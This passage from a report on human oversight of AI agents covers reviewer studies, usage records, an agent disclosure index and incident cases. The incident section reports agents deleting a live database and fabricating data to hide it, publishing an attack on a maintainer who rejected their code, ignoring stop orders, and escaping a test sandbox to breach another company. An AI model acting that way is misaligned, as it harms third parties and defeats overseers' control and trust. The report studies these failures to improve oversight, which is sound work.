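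How an agent's work is summarised also seems to matter. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised this 39% of the time using a flowchart of its steps and 65% of the time using a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, though the two formats were tested on different questions. Participants often accepted a wrong answer because the steps looked reasonable. In the last study, a new interface based on the list helped people find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the wrong answer than people using the ordinary trace.

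Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, found similar overconfidence among 36 people with at least basic programming skills. A coding agent wrote short programs for them, some of which contained an error that the automatic checks missed. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality, but participants fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden errors. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. A warning like the one Article 14 requires about automation bias may therefore do little by itself.

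Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the hidden error and 5.8 minutes on the others. They may have spent some of the extra time repairing the error, so the difference doesn't prove that slower checking finds more errors. Seeing the agent fail seemed to make people briefly more alert. They caught 12 of 24 hidden errors that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

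### Permission requests

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for tuning out repeated requests. Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), but reject 39% of the plans it presents.

The 97% approval rate does not prove that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve the same share if 97% of the requests were safe. To measure how well people review, a researcher has to include requests that reviewers should refuse.

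Anthropic tested whether people would refuse a dangerous command during a coding session. Partway through the session, it replaced the text of one ordinary permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of the 1,053 paid testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. Auto mode, an automated check that reviews each action in place of the user, blocked 89% of the same commands.

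People caught only six commands that the automated check missed, so using both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The testers were also not working on their own projects, and a developer whose own database was at risk might read the commands more carefully. Still, the gap between people and the automated check is so large that a company should not rely on routine approvals without testing them.

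How well people judge an agent's requests can depend considerably on what the requests show. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, had 80 volunteers each judge 12 requests from an agent, half of them unsafe. In one example, the user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so the request looks harmless unless the reviewer knows where the file's contents came from.

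| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of the action's combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

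Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The consequence statement may have helped further, but the difference between the last two rows is compatible with no effect. The statement did not appear to help when a violation depended on a connection across several steps, where it might have been most useful. Reviewers approved 7 of 30 such unsafe requests with either display.

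Even with the shortest description, these volunteers refused 45% of the unsafe requests, far more than Anthropic's testers did. The two tests differed in their tasks and displays, and also in how often unsafe requests appeared. On average, half the requests shown to Hossain and colleagues' volunteers were unsafe, while Anthropic's testers saw one unsafe request in a whole session. Real work is probably closer to Anthropic's test in this respect, because people would soon stop using an agent if half its requests were dangerous.

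### How much review a shop can afford

The following figures for the late-parcel agent are invented. Suppose it takes 2,000 actions a day and a clerk needs 30 seconds to review each one. Reviewing everything takes

2,000 × 30 seconds = 60,000 seconds

or almost 17 hours, which is more than two full-time jobs. At the median speeds in Hossain and colleagues' study, it would take between 9 and 21 hours. Reviewing only the riskiest 5% means looking at 100 actions, which takes 50 minutes.

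Everything then depends on picking the right 5%. If *r* is the share of harmful actions that reach the clerk and *c* is the share of those that she catches, then

share of harmful actions prevented = r × c

Suppose 20 of the day's 2,000 actions are harmful. A random 5% sample would include one of them on average. A good selection rule might send her 16, and if she catches three quarters of those, she prevents 12. If she reviews all 2,000 actions but fatigue reduces her catch rate to that of Anthropic's testers, she prevents about three. Fifty minutes of careful review could therefore prevent more harm than 17 hours of reviewing everything, provided that the selection rule is good and the shorter workload keeps her attentive.

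*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) makes the same argument with a mathematical model. Each request for review uses up some of a reviewer's limited attention, so a system that refers 500 actions a day may be less safe than one that refers five. The decline during Anthropic's sessions fits the model, although the model was not a test of human reviewers.

Reviewing every action also delays legitimate work. Volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' experiment refused about 14% of safe requests even with the best display. At that rate, a clerk who reviewed every action would refuse about 280 legitimate ones a day, compared with about 12 if she saw only the selected 100.

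A reviewer should check the actions where she can help most, which are not always the ones most likely to fail. The agent may often fail to find a parcel that the courier has lost, but the clerk cannot find it either. Her time would be better spent on a doubtful refund that she can settle by checking the order. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Calibration Is Not Control* on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. They trained a system to predict the benefit of intervening instead of the chance of failure. This cut the average shortfall relative to the best possible decision from 0.51 to 0.09, although the gains were small on two tests of reasoning.

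Attackers can also exploit the selection rule, for instance by keeping each refund below £50. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks meant to tire reviewers out or show them harmless-looking summaries. The shop could reduce both risks by adding a few randomly chosen small refunds to the clerk's queue.

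### Approval that only shifts blame

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, has made an influential case against policies that rely on human oversight. He argues that people often cannot do the checking these policies require. The promise of human oversight can then make a flawed system seem acceptable and shift responsibility from the people who chose it to the person operating it.

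The argument applies well to the shop if one clerk has to review 2,000 requests a day. She cannot read them all, but her name is on every approval. When a refund goes to a stranger, the manager who bought the agent can point out that she approved it. The shop is still responsible to its customers, but inside the company the blame falls on the person with the least power to change the system.

Mitchell and colleagues extend this criticism to agents. They argue that users currently do almost all the work of oversight, and must judge a stream of actions they cannot follow while pursuing their own goals. They also argue that using agents for long periods weakens the skills that oversight requires. Much of their evidence for this comes from other kinds of automation and from people's own accounts, so it is still unclear how quickly agents weaken these skills, or in whom.

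The experiments strongly support Green's criticism of approvals that nobody has tested. But human approval can work, since Hossain and colleagues' volunteers stopped three quarters of the unsafe requests when they had the right information. A company can therefore answer the criticism by measuring what its reviewers catch, though simply having reviewers is not enough.

### Making oversight do some work

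Reserving approval for actions that nobody can undo can make it more useful. IMDA recommends approval points for high-stakes or irreversible actions, and the tiers at Dayos partly follow this principle. A shop can also make more of its actions reversible, for instance by holding refunds for an hour so that a clerk can object. The hold works only if someone checks the queue, and it delays every honest customer's refund.

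Limits on an agent's permissions work even when nobody is paying attention. A daily cap of £500 on refunds would stop an attacker from taking £5,000 in small amounts in a day. Hossain and colleagues tested a related control that tracks where an agent's data came from and blocks actions that break the user's limits or that it cannot verify. With one agent, it reduced the share of runs in which an unsafe action took effect from 43.3% to 5.0%. Fixed limits restrict the damage from bad judgement but do not correct it, because they cannot distinguish a fair refund from an unfair one.

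Sampling finished work shows how often the agent goes wrong. If 20 of the day's 2,000 actions are harmful and the clerk checks a random 100, she has about a 36% chance of finding none. Over five such days, that chance falls below 1%. Sampling can therefore reveal a recurring fault within a week, but it cannot protect the customers harmed before then.

Reviewers need testing too. IMDA suggests monitoring how often they override the agent and how quickly they respond. A reviewer who approves every request in two seconds is probably not reading them, but a low override rate could also mean that the agent makes few mistakes. Planting bad requests shows more clearly whether reviewers catch errors. If a reviewer catches 24 out of 30, their true catch rate is probably between 61% and 92%. The planted requests must resemble real ones and have no effect if approved.

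A poor score should not automatically count against the clerk. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) recommends assigning oversight only to people who have the time, training, authority and expertise to intervene meaningfully. If she misses half the planted requests because she has ten seconds for each, the shop should reduce her workload or the agent's permissions.

### What carries over to agents

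The weaknesses found in people supervising narrow systems seem to carry over to agents. People relax when a system usually works, they accept plausible output, and their confidence is a poor guide to whether they have checked properly. The programmers studied by Dissanayake and colleagues and Anthropic's testers showed these weaknesses while supervising agents, so a company has no good reason to assume that its own staff don't have them.

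The rates at which people caught errors in earlier experiments do not readily apply to agents. A loan officer judges one score, while an agent's supervisor may have to connect a harmless-looking request with something that happened ten steps earlier. The experiments so far have also been short, and most participants had little at stake. None shows how an experienced clerk performs after six months with an agent that makes one serious mistake a week, or how many agents she can supervise at once. Answering those questions would require long trials in real workplaces, with planted errors as rare as real ones and a comparison group that has limits and automated checks but no human supervisor.

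## Records and surveys of agents in use

Companies that sell agents keep records of what the agents do, and these records provide some evidence from real workplaces. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on two sets of records from late 2025 and early 2026. One covers Claude Code sessions from start to finish. The other is a sample of 998,481 tool calls made through Anthropic's API, which other companies use to build Claude into their own products.

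The Claude Code records show whole runs, but those runs mostly involve writing software. The API records cover thousands of customers, but Anthropic cannot reliably link separate requests into a single run. If the online shop's refund agent ran on Claude, the sample might include a refund without the order lookup that led to it. For privacy reasons, Anthropic's researchers cannot inspect the underlying data, so they have Claude classify it. They also cannot see agents that run on other companies' models, or any checks a customer makes after Claude finishes.

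### How long agents run

A turn in Claude Code lasts from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn takes about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat.

Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. The length of turns is weak support for this, since it can't be compared directly with METR's time horizons. Data from Anthropic's own staff are better evidence, though few other workforces know the product so well. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, while their average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

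In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied OpenAI's Codex records and found a similar gap between the company and its customers. The figures are for the weeks before 11 June 2026, and "output" means the text and code generated in Codex and ChatGPT combined.

| Group | Active users who used Codex | Codex's share of output | Codex users who ran several agents at once |
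|---|---|---|---|
| People with personal accounts | Under 1% | 16.5% | 36.1% |
| People with business accounts | 17.3% | 63.3% | 32.6% |
| OpenAI's staff | Almost all | 99.8% | 89.3% |

On 11 June, the median OpenAI employee ran Codex for a total of 2.5 hours. An employee at the 99th percentile ran about 71 hours of agent work in an average day, equivalent to three agents working around the clock. Johnston and colleagues consider OpenAI atypical because its staff have no usage limits and get plenty of training. They present its usage as a preview of what may happen elsewhere once agents are as cheap and familiar there.

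These running times leave out the cases that best fit the idea of acting without prompts. Anthropic measured turns only in interactive sessions, and Johnston and colleagues excluded runs started by batch scripts. A refund agent that starts every night on a schedule could be missing from both. The user may also be watching throughout a long turn in an interactive session, so a long running time doesn't necessarily mean the agent was unattended.

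### Who decides, and who steps in

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines who makes the decisions during a session. It covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, and Claude again did the classifying. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished. Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run.

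Each prompt led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes to more than 100. Users whom Claude rated as experts in the task averaged about 12 actions per prompt, compared with about five for novices, and their sessions succeeded more often. A long run may therefore mean that the user gave precise instructions, and is not by itself a sign of carelessness.

People give Claude Code more freedom as they gain experience. According to Anthropic's February figures, users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted it more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching for trouble.

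That is plausible, but there are other explanations. Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, so some users may have been changing a setting they disliked. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. People who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it long before their 750th session, leaving a more trusting group.

The interruption rate also doesn't show whether users catch dangerous actions. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Preventing harm is not listed among the five most common reasons. The experiments with planted errors suggest that a user can interrupt often and still miss a command that deletes a database.

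Claude Code also stops on its own to ask questions, and on complex tasks it does so more often than people interrupt it. In 35% of these stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval before acting. Anthropic treats this as a useful form of oversight but acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

By the summer, many users had turned off much of the checking. Anthropic reported in August that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission requests switched off. As of June, almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that automatically approved some commands, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. The automated check is now the default on several plans, so the February figures reflect a way of working that the product no longer encourages.

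Anthropic also compared real sessions with and without the automated check. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June, severe harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. These figures are more relevant to harm than an approval rate, but users chose their own mode and may have used the two for different work. The percentages also don't measure how often harm occurs in ordinary use, because every session compared had already been flagged.

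Anthropic uses its February records to argue that regulators should not require a person to approve every action. The records show that many people abandon step-by-step approval when they can, but not that watching an agent and interrupting it is safer. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that work for longer without stopping.

### How many actions are risky

In the API sample, Anthropic found that 80% of tool calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of calls overall, 67% for complex work and 87% for the simplest tasks. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible.

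Anthropic considers the 73% an upper bound, because Claude sometimes detected a person's involvement where there was none. But some customers may review an agent's work in their own systems, where Anthropic can't see it, so the true share of actions that a person checks at some point could be higher or lower than 73%.

The 0.8% figure is even harder to apply to a particular business. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where an agent may edit the same file dozens of times and each edit adds a harmless action to the total. Suppose the shop's agent makes four calls per complaint, to look up the order, check the tracking, pay the refund and email the customer. Its 2,000 daily actions would then include 500 emails. Anthropic gives emailing a customer as an example of an irreversible action, so the shop would have at least 500 irreversible actions a day, compared with 16 if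 the 0.8% average applied.

Claude also scored the actions for risk and autonomy on scales from 1 to 10, and Anthropic averaged the scores for groups of similar actions. Most groups scored low on risk, some surprisingly so. Trading cryptocurrency autonomously for profit got 2.2, lower than the 4.4 for retrieving patients' medical records for users who asked for them. Anthropic can't tell whether the trades were real, and it believes many of the riskiest-looking actions were security tests. It leaves out groups with too few calls or customers, so a rare but dangerous use might not appear.

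Outsiders can also use public data on tools to follow what agents can do. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, collected 177,436 tools built for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. Stein, who works at the UK's AI Security Institute, sorted the tools by whether they read data, analyse data or change something. Tools that change something rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Much of the increase came from general-purpose tools, such as those that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer.

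This is consistent with Anthropic's 0.8%, because most changes, such as edits to a file, can be undone. It also means that the range of actions agents can take is growing. Stein measured use by downloads and could not observe whether agents ever called the tools, so the 65% is not a share of actions. A regulator can use this method without asking an AI company for its logs. Stein tracked tools for making payments as part of a trial with the UK's financial authorities.

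Researchers outside the companies can also study *AgentLogs* (2026), a dataset of more than 28 million tool calls by agents on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It includes the prompts, the models' reasoning and the sessions that failed. But nearly all the sessions come from one agent, GitHub's Copilot, working in public projects. The dataset would not include the activity of a company's private customer service agent.

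### What developers disclose

Usage records cover one company or product at a time. To compare products, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, recorded 45 pieces of information about each of 30 agents, as of 31 December 2025. An agent had to meet four criteria:

1. **Autonomy.** It can do most of a task with little oversight, which corresponds at least to the collaborator level in Feng and colleagues' scale.
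2. **Goal complexity.** It can break a broad goal into parts and reliably make at least three tool calls by itself.
3. **Environmental interaction.** It can choose its tools and has permission to change things on a computer.
4. **Generality.** It can handle vague instructions and adapt to new tasks.

The product also had to be prominent, publicly available and usable without engineering skills. The index therefore leaves out specialised agents and those that companies use only internally. The shop's refund agent would not qualify, although the platform used to build it might. Of the 30 agents, 12 are chat products with tools, five operate a web browser and 13 are platforms that businesses use to build agents.

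Autonomy differed between the three groups and within single products. Chat assistants mostly worked at levels 1 to 3 on the five-level scale, and browser agents at levels 4 and 5. On the business platforms, a person typically makes most of the decisions while designing an agent, but once in service the agent may run at levels 3 to 5, triggered by a new email or a database change. HubSpot's Breeze, for example, requires approval for actions by default, but agents that start automatically can run without it.

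Staufer and colleagues found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents. They found none for four others that can run autonomously, including Breeze and IBM's watsonx. Some business platforms only let the customer stop every agent at once or withdraw an individual agent from service. The shop might then have to shut down its stock-ordering agent to stop one that was paying bad refunds.

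Staufer and colleagues found 21 agents with no documented practice of telling users or third parties by default that they are dealing with AI. Seven agents have published, stable technical details that let a website recognise them, while six explicitly make their traffic look like it comes from an ordinary person's browser. Only ChatGPT Agent signs its requests cryptographically, which lets a website verify where they came from. Without such identification, a business that receives a false order may struggle to find out whose agent placed it.

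Information about safety was scarcer still. Of the 240 safety fields, eight for each agent, 135 had no public information. Business platforms had the largest gaps, with 66% of their safety fields empty, compared with 44% for chat products. Only ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use had safety evaluations specific to the agent, although a case study in the same paper counts just two such agents. Twenty-three of the 30 agents had no information about testing by outsiders.

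Nearly all the agents depend on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. A fault in one model could therefore affect many products, but evaluators also have fewer models to test. Testing the models is not enough, because each product adds its own tools and permissions.

A developer may have done testing even if the field is empty. Staufer and colleagues used only public information and correspondence, and did not test the agents themselves. They gave developers four weeks to correct their entries, but received substantive comments on only four of the 30. Their findings are stronger evidence of poor disclosure than of poor safety. This distinction makes little practical difference to a shop choosing between two products, because the shop can't rely on tests it never sees.

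### What surveys count as an agent

Adoption figures vary widely, partly because "agent" can refer to a type of product or to what a product does. Johnston and colleagues classify Codex as agentic and ChatGPT as conversational. They also counted how often each used an outside tool. In one week of June 2026, Codex used one in 60.3% of turns and ChatGPT in 21.9%. If tool use is the test, more than a fifth of ChatGPT's turns were agentic and about two fifths of Codex's were not.

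How widespread agent use appears also depends on the denominator. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reports more than five million weekly Codex users in early June, about a fifth of them knowledge workers other than developers. Yet fewer than 1% of OpenAI's active personal-account users had used Codex in the previous four weeks.

Surveys of companies produce higher figures. In a mid-2025 McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies, 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents. That share would include both a firm where one team tried an agent for a week and a firm that runs its whole help desk on agents. Staufer and colleagues cite the survey with a warning about hype and conflicts of interest. Stein adds that surveys of users often don't distinguish agents from language models in general.

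Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports on surveys by VentureBeat, a technology news site, of organisations that deploy autonomous agents. In August, 56% either already let agents make certain changes to live systems after automated checks alone or were preparing to allow this within a year, down from 75% in July. Plumb takes the fall as a sign of growing caution, but such a large change in one month could also come from a different mix of respondents. Both figures include organisations that were still preparing, so neither is the share that now let agents make such changes without human review.

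*Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) draws on people who build agents, combining 306 survey responses with 20 interviews on uses such as insurance claims and customer care. According to Anthropic's summary, it found that agents "tend to be simple and human-supervised".

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports a survey and interviews on what software practitioners want from the agents they use. In the survey, 56.1% wanted finer control over permissions or resources, and 57.9% wanted lasting information or logs of what the agent had done. One respondent wanted to confine agents to selected folders and tools to avoid having to pay constant attention. Only 8.4% of survey respondents said agents were not transparent. Among the interviewees, six said this, four found agents transparent and three found them partly so. The difference may reflect the small number of interviewees, but talking through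 actual experiences may also bring out doubts that a multiple-choice question misses.

Some survey questions ask for workers' opinions of AI rather than what they delegate to it. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) launched a survey of Claude users and later linked about 9,700 sets of answers to usage records. It asked respondents what share of their work AI could do entirely on its own now, and what share they expected it to handle in 12 months. Nearly six in ten chose a higher band for 12 months ahead, and over a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks by then.

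The question was about what AI in general could do, so the answers can't show how much work people hand to agents. The sample was also unusual. About 30% of respondents had computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of American workers, and Anthropic excluded people with fewer than five sessions in the period studied. Those who delegated most to Claude were the most optimistic about their pay and job security. They may have benefited from delegating, or optimists may delegate more readily.

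### Whether agents really act alone

The records mostly show people starting agents during working hours. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Kharazian, 2026) examined AI use among business customers of Ramp, a corporate card provider. If agents worked around the clock, each day would account for about 14% of the week's tokens. Sunday's share fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, almost the same as Sunday's share of card transactions.

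Kharazian concludes that employees start and supervise most of this activity. The weekly pattern is good evidence about when work starts but much weaker evidence about supervision. An agent that answers customers' emails will do less on Sundays if customers send fewer emails then, whether or not anybody checks its replies. Sunday's share could also fall while unattended weekend work grew, if weekday use grew faster.

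Surveys and usage records seem to disagree partly because surveys count companies while records count runs. A company that lets agents change live systems without review can truthfully report this in a survey, even if it happens only twice a month and almost all of the company's token use is supervised. In a usage record, those changes would appear as two runs among thousands.

"Supervised" can also mean different things. The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* variously set limits in advance, watched the agent work or reviewed the final result. Anthropic describes how Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, runs research agents overnight and has their proposed code changes ready for review by morning. A person checks the changes before Nuro adopts them, but nobody needs to watch the agents work. The same arrangement would suit the shop's draft replies to customers but not its refunds,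 which would already have gone out by morning.

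## Incidents in which automated systems caused harm

Usage records mostly cover ordinary work that goes well. Evidence of the harm that bad runs cause, and of who could have prevented it, comes from a few incidents that somebody investigated or described in detail. The oldest case here did not involve a language model.

### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its router SMARS split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges without a person approving them. The fullest account of the router's failure is the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator.

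Knight Capital's order router still contained code that the firm had stopped using in 2003. That code had relied on a counter to stop it from sending more orders once a customer's order was complete. Knight moved the counter in 2005 and never retested the old code. In late July 2012, a technician installed new software on seven of the router's eight servers and missed the last one. The new software reused a switch that had once activated the old code. When the market opened on 1 August, the switch activated the old code on the eighth server, which began sending orders with no working counter to stop it.

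In about 45 minutes, Knight's automated system turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 1,500 trades a second. Knight unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of shares and sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading, so some other traders got worse prices than they otherwise would have and some got better ones.

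Knight's staff had chances to prevent or stop the unwanted trading. Before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned an error in the router, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. After the opening, senior employees saw a huge position building in one account. Their monitoring screen did not display the account's $2 million limit, sound an alarm or block further orders. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second that morning, so an automatic cut-off at the limit would have stopped the trading almost at once.

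The SEC had already adopted its market access rule in November 2010, and it took full effect a year later. The rule requires brokers to have controls reasonably designed to block erroneous orders and orders above preset credit and capital limits. Brokers must review those controls regularly, and their chief executives must certify them. These duties apply because the broker has access to the market, whether it trades for customers or with its own money, and do not depend on how its software makes decisions.

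Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the first case under Rule 15c3-5 and had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls (SEC, 2013). Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* advised other firms with market access to check whether they had the same gaps.

The Knight case supports the view that older rules for automation can cover unattended software. The SEC's rule required automatic limits rather than human approval of each order, which would have been impractical at 1,500 orders a second. Knight had not complied with the rule, so it did not prevent the loss. The rule also covers only one industry, in which errors are fairly easy to measure. No comparable rule required a software company to protect its customers' databases.

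### Replit, July 2025

Replit sells an agent that builds software from instructions in plain English. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a business network for software companies, tried it for 12 days. The agent could write code and change the software's live database. It deleted the database even though Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing was to change. The OECD's AI incident monitor entry *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) reports that the agent also fabricated data that concealed the error.

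The deletion harmed Lemkin and his business, but less than it first appeared. The agent wrote that Lemkin could not restore an earlier version of the data, but Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered it manually. His only protection beforehand was an instruction, which could not block a command. Replit could have prevented the deletion by denying the agent access to live data.

After the incident, Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, announced that the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones, improve its system for restoring data and add a mode in which the agent can only plan. He also promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation, according to NDTV.

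Much of the press coverage relied on the agent's own explanation. Tom's Hardware quotes output in which the agent wrote that it "panicked instead of thinking" and rated the damage at 95 out of 100. This is poor evidence of the cause, because a language model generates such explanations in the same way as any other text, and this agent had already been wrong about restoring the data. It also wrote that it had destroyed "months of work", which is hard to reconcile with a 12-day experiment. A log of the commands it ran would be much better evidence.

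### Personal agents, February 2026

OpenClaw is a free program that runs an agent on a user's own computer, with access to whatever accounts the user connects. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a popular library for drawing charts in Python. Scott Shambaugh, a matplotlib maintainer, rejected the change. The agent responded with a link to a blog post it had written attacking Shambaugh, as Willison described in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026).

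The person who ran the agent later came forward anonymously, and Shambaugh published their statement in a follow-up post on The Shamblog, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The operator had set the agent up to find and fix bugs in scientific software, submit the changes and blog about its work. The agent managed its own schedule of reminders. When it reported that somebody had commented on its work, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, but left the agent running for six days afterwards.

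The operator had taken precautions, mainly for their own benefit. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with separate accounts, which protected the operator's personal data but not Shambaugh. The operator also switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing. Requiring approval before each blog post would have caused little inconvenience, since nobody was waiting for the posts.

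How far the agent acted alone is uncertain. Shambaugh, the injured party, estimates a 75% chance that it wrote the piece without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an agent. The agent's posts and code came in one continuous 59-hour stretch, too quickly for a person to have done the research by hand, which supports the first explanation. However, the operator's anonymity and the lack of activity logs beyond what the agent did on the code-sharing site GitHub count against it.

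The agent's personality file makes the question harder. It contained lines such as "Don't stand down", but also "Don't be an asshole". The agent could edit the file, and the operator did not know when some of the more combative lines had appeared. It is therefore possible that nobody chose the instructions that best explain the attack.

The incident ended informally. The agent published an apology but left the attack online. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account became inactive.

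A second OpenClaw agent harmed its own user that month. Summer Yue, a director of AI safety and alignment at Meta, had told the agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting her emails in bulk. She used her phone to order it to stop, but it kept going, and she had to run to the computer it was working on, according to Krebs on Security (2026). The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) puts the loss at hundreds of emails. Yue was an expert and noticed the problem while it was happening, but she lacked a stop control that worked remotely.

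### OpenAI's tests and Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, agents undergoing internal cybersecurity tests at OpenAI escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They had been assigned only the test exercises. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials, but saw no sign of tampering with the public models it hosts.

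Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI said its models were behind the attack (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed that OpenAI had meant no harm.

Only OpenAI could have prevented the intrusion. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one of its teams had noticed warning signs in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not grasp the significance of those signs. OpenAI had also left out many of the safeguards it applies to products, because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do. In a later test, the models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's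 usual instructions and surrounding software.

OpenAI also calculates that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably too favorable, because OpenAI had already used hindsight to improve the system. The company paused some training and wrote clearer rules on who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, staff are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

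The case raises a governance question that the parcel example does not, because it involved no shop, customer or product. OpenAI was the developer, deployer and user, and the third party had no part in the test. Much product regulation applies too late to cover such a case. The EU's high-risk test, for instance, depends largely on a system's intended purpose, and the model that drove the intrusion was for internal research only. *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* (Stan, 2026) adds that Anthropic's models also breached outside organisations during testing.

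The market access rule is one possible model for filling the gap, because its duties begin when a broker connects to the market, whether or not it sells anything. A similar rule for AI companies could require them to contain and monitor any system that can reach other people's computers, and to tell victims promptly if containment fails. The rule would have to depend on what a system can do. One based on the access a company intends to grant would have missed these agents, because OpenAI had not intended them to have open access to the internet.

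### The Binance theft, October 2026

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. According to the company's account, which Reuters summarised in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance*, an employee downloaded a tool in June that the hackers had tampered with, and another engineer downloaded malicious code in September after a fake job interview. On 20 October, the attacker used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two more computers, then launched the theft from one of them nine days later.

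Binance froze about $2.85 billion, but the hackers were still withdrawing funds nearly four hours after the first theft. Binance said it was repaying the customers who had lost money. The FBI blames a North Korean group, and North Korea denies it.

It is debatable whether the Binance hack counts as an AI incident. Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that only the use of the victim's AI tool was new. The fake recruiter, malicious files, reused credentials and overly broad permission were all familiar, and none of them required an AI model. He says the attacker used the tool "as part of reaching two more engineers' computers", which could equally describe an agent that carried out actions or a chatbot that answered questions for someone already inside the network.

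The tool played a part in the events that led to the theft, but the attacker might have reached the same computers without it. Binance's own adoption of AI may have contributed less directly. Yi He, its co-chief executive, said in November that the company had loosened some staff permissions during the year's push to use AI, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year’s AI Push*. Binance is now restricting employees to the information their jobs require and bringing in three outside security firms for audits. She may not have meant the permissions that the hackers exploited. If she did, the theft supports the long-standing advice to limit staff access, which would apply even if the AI tool had never acted by itself.

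### The cases compared

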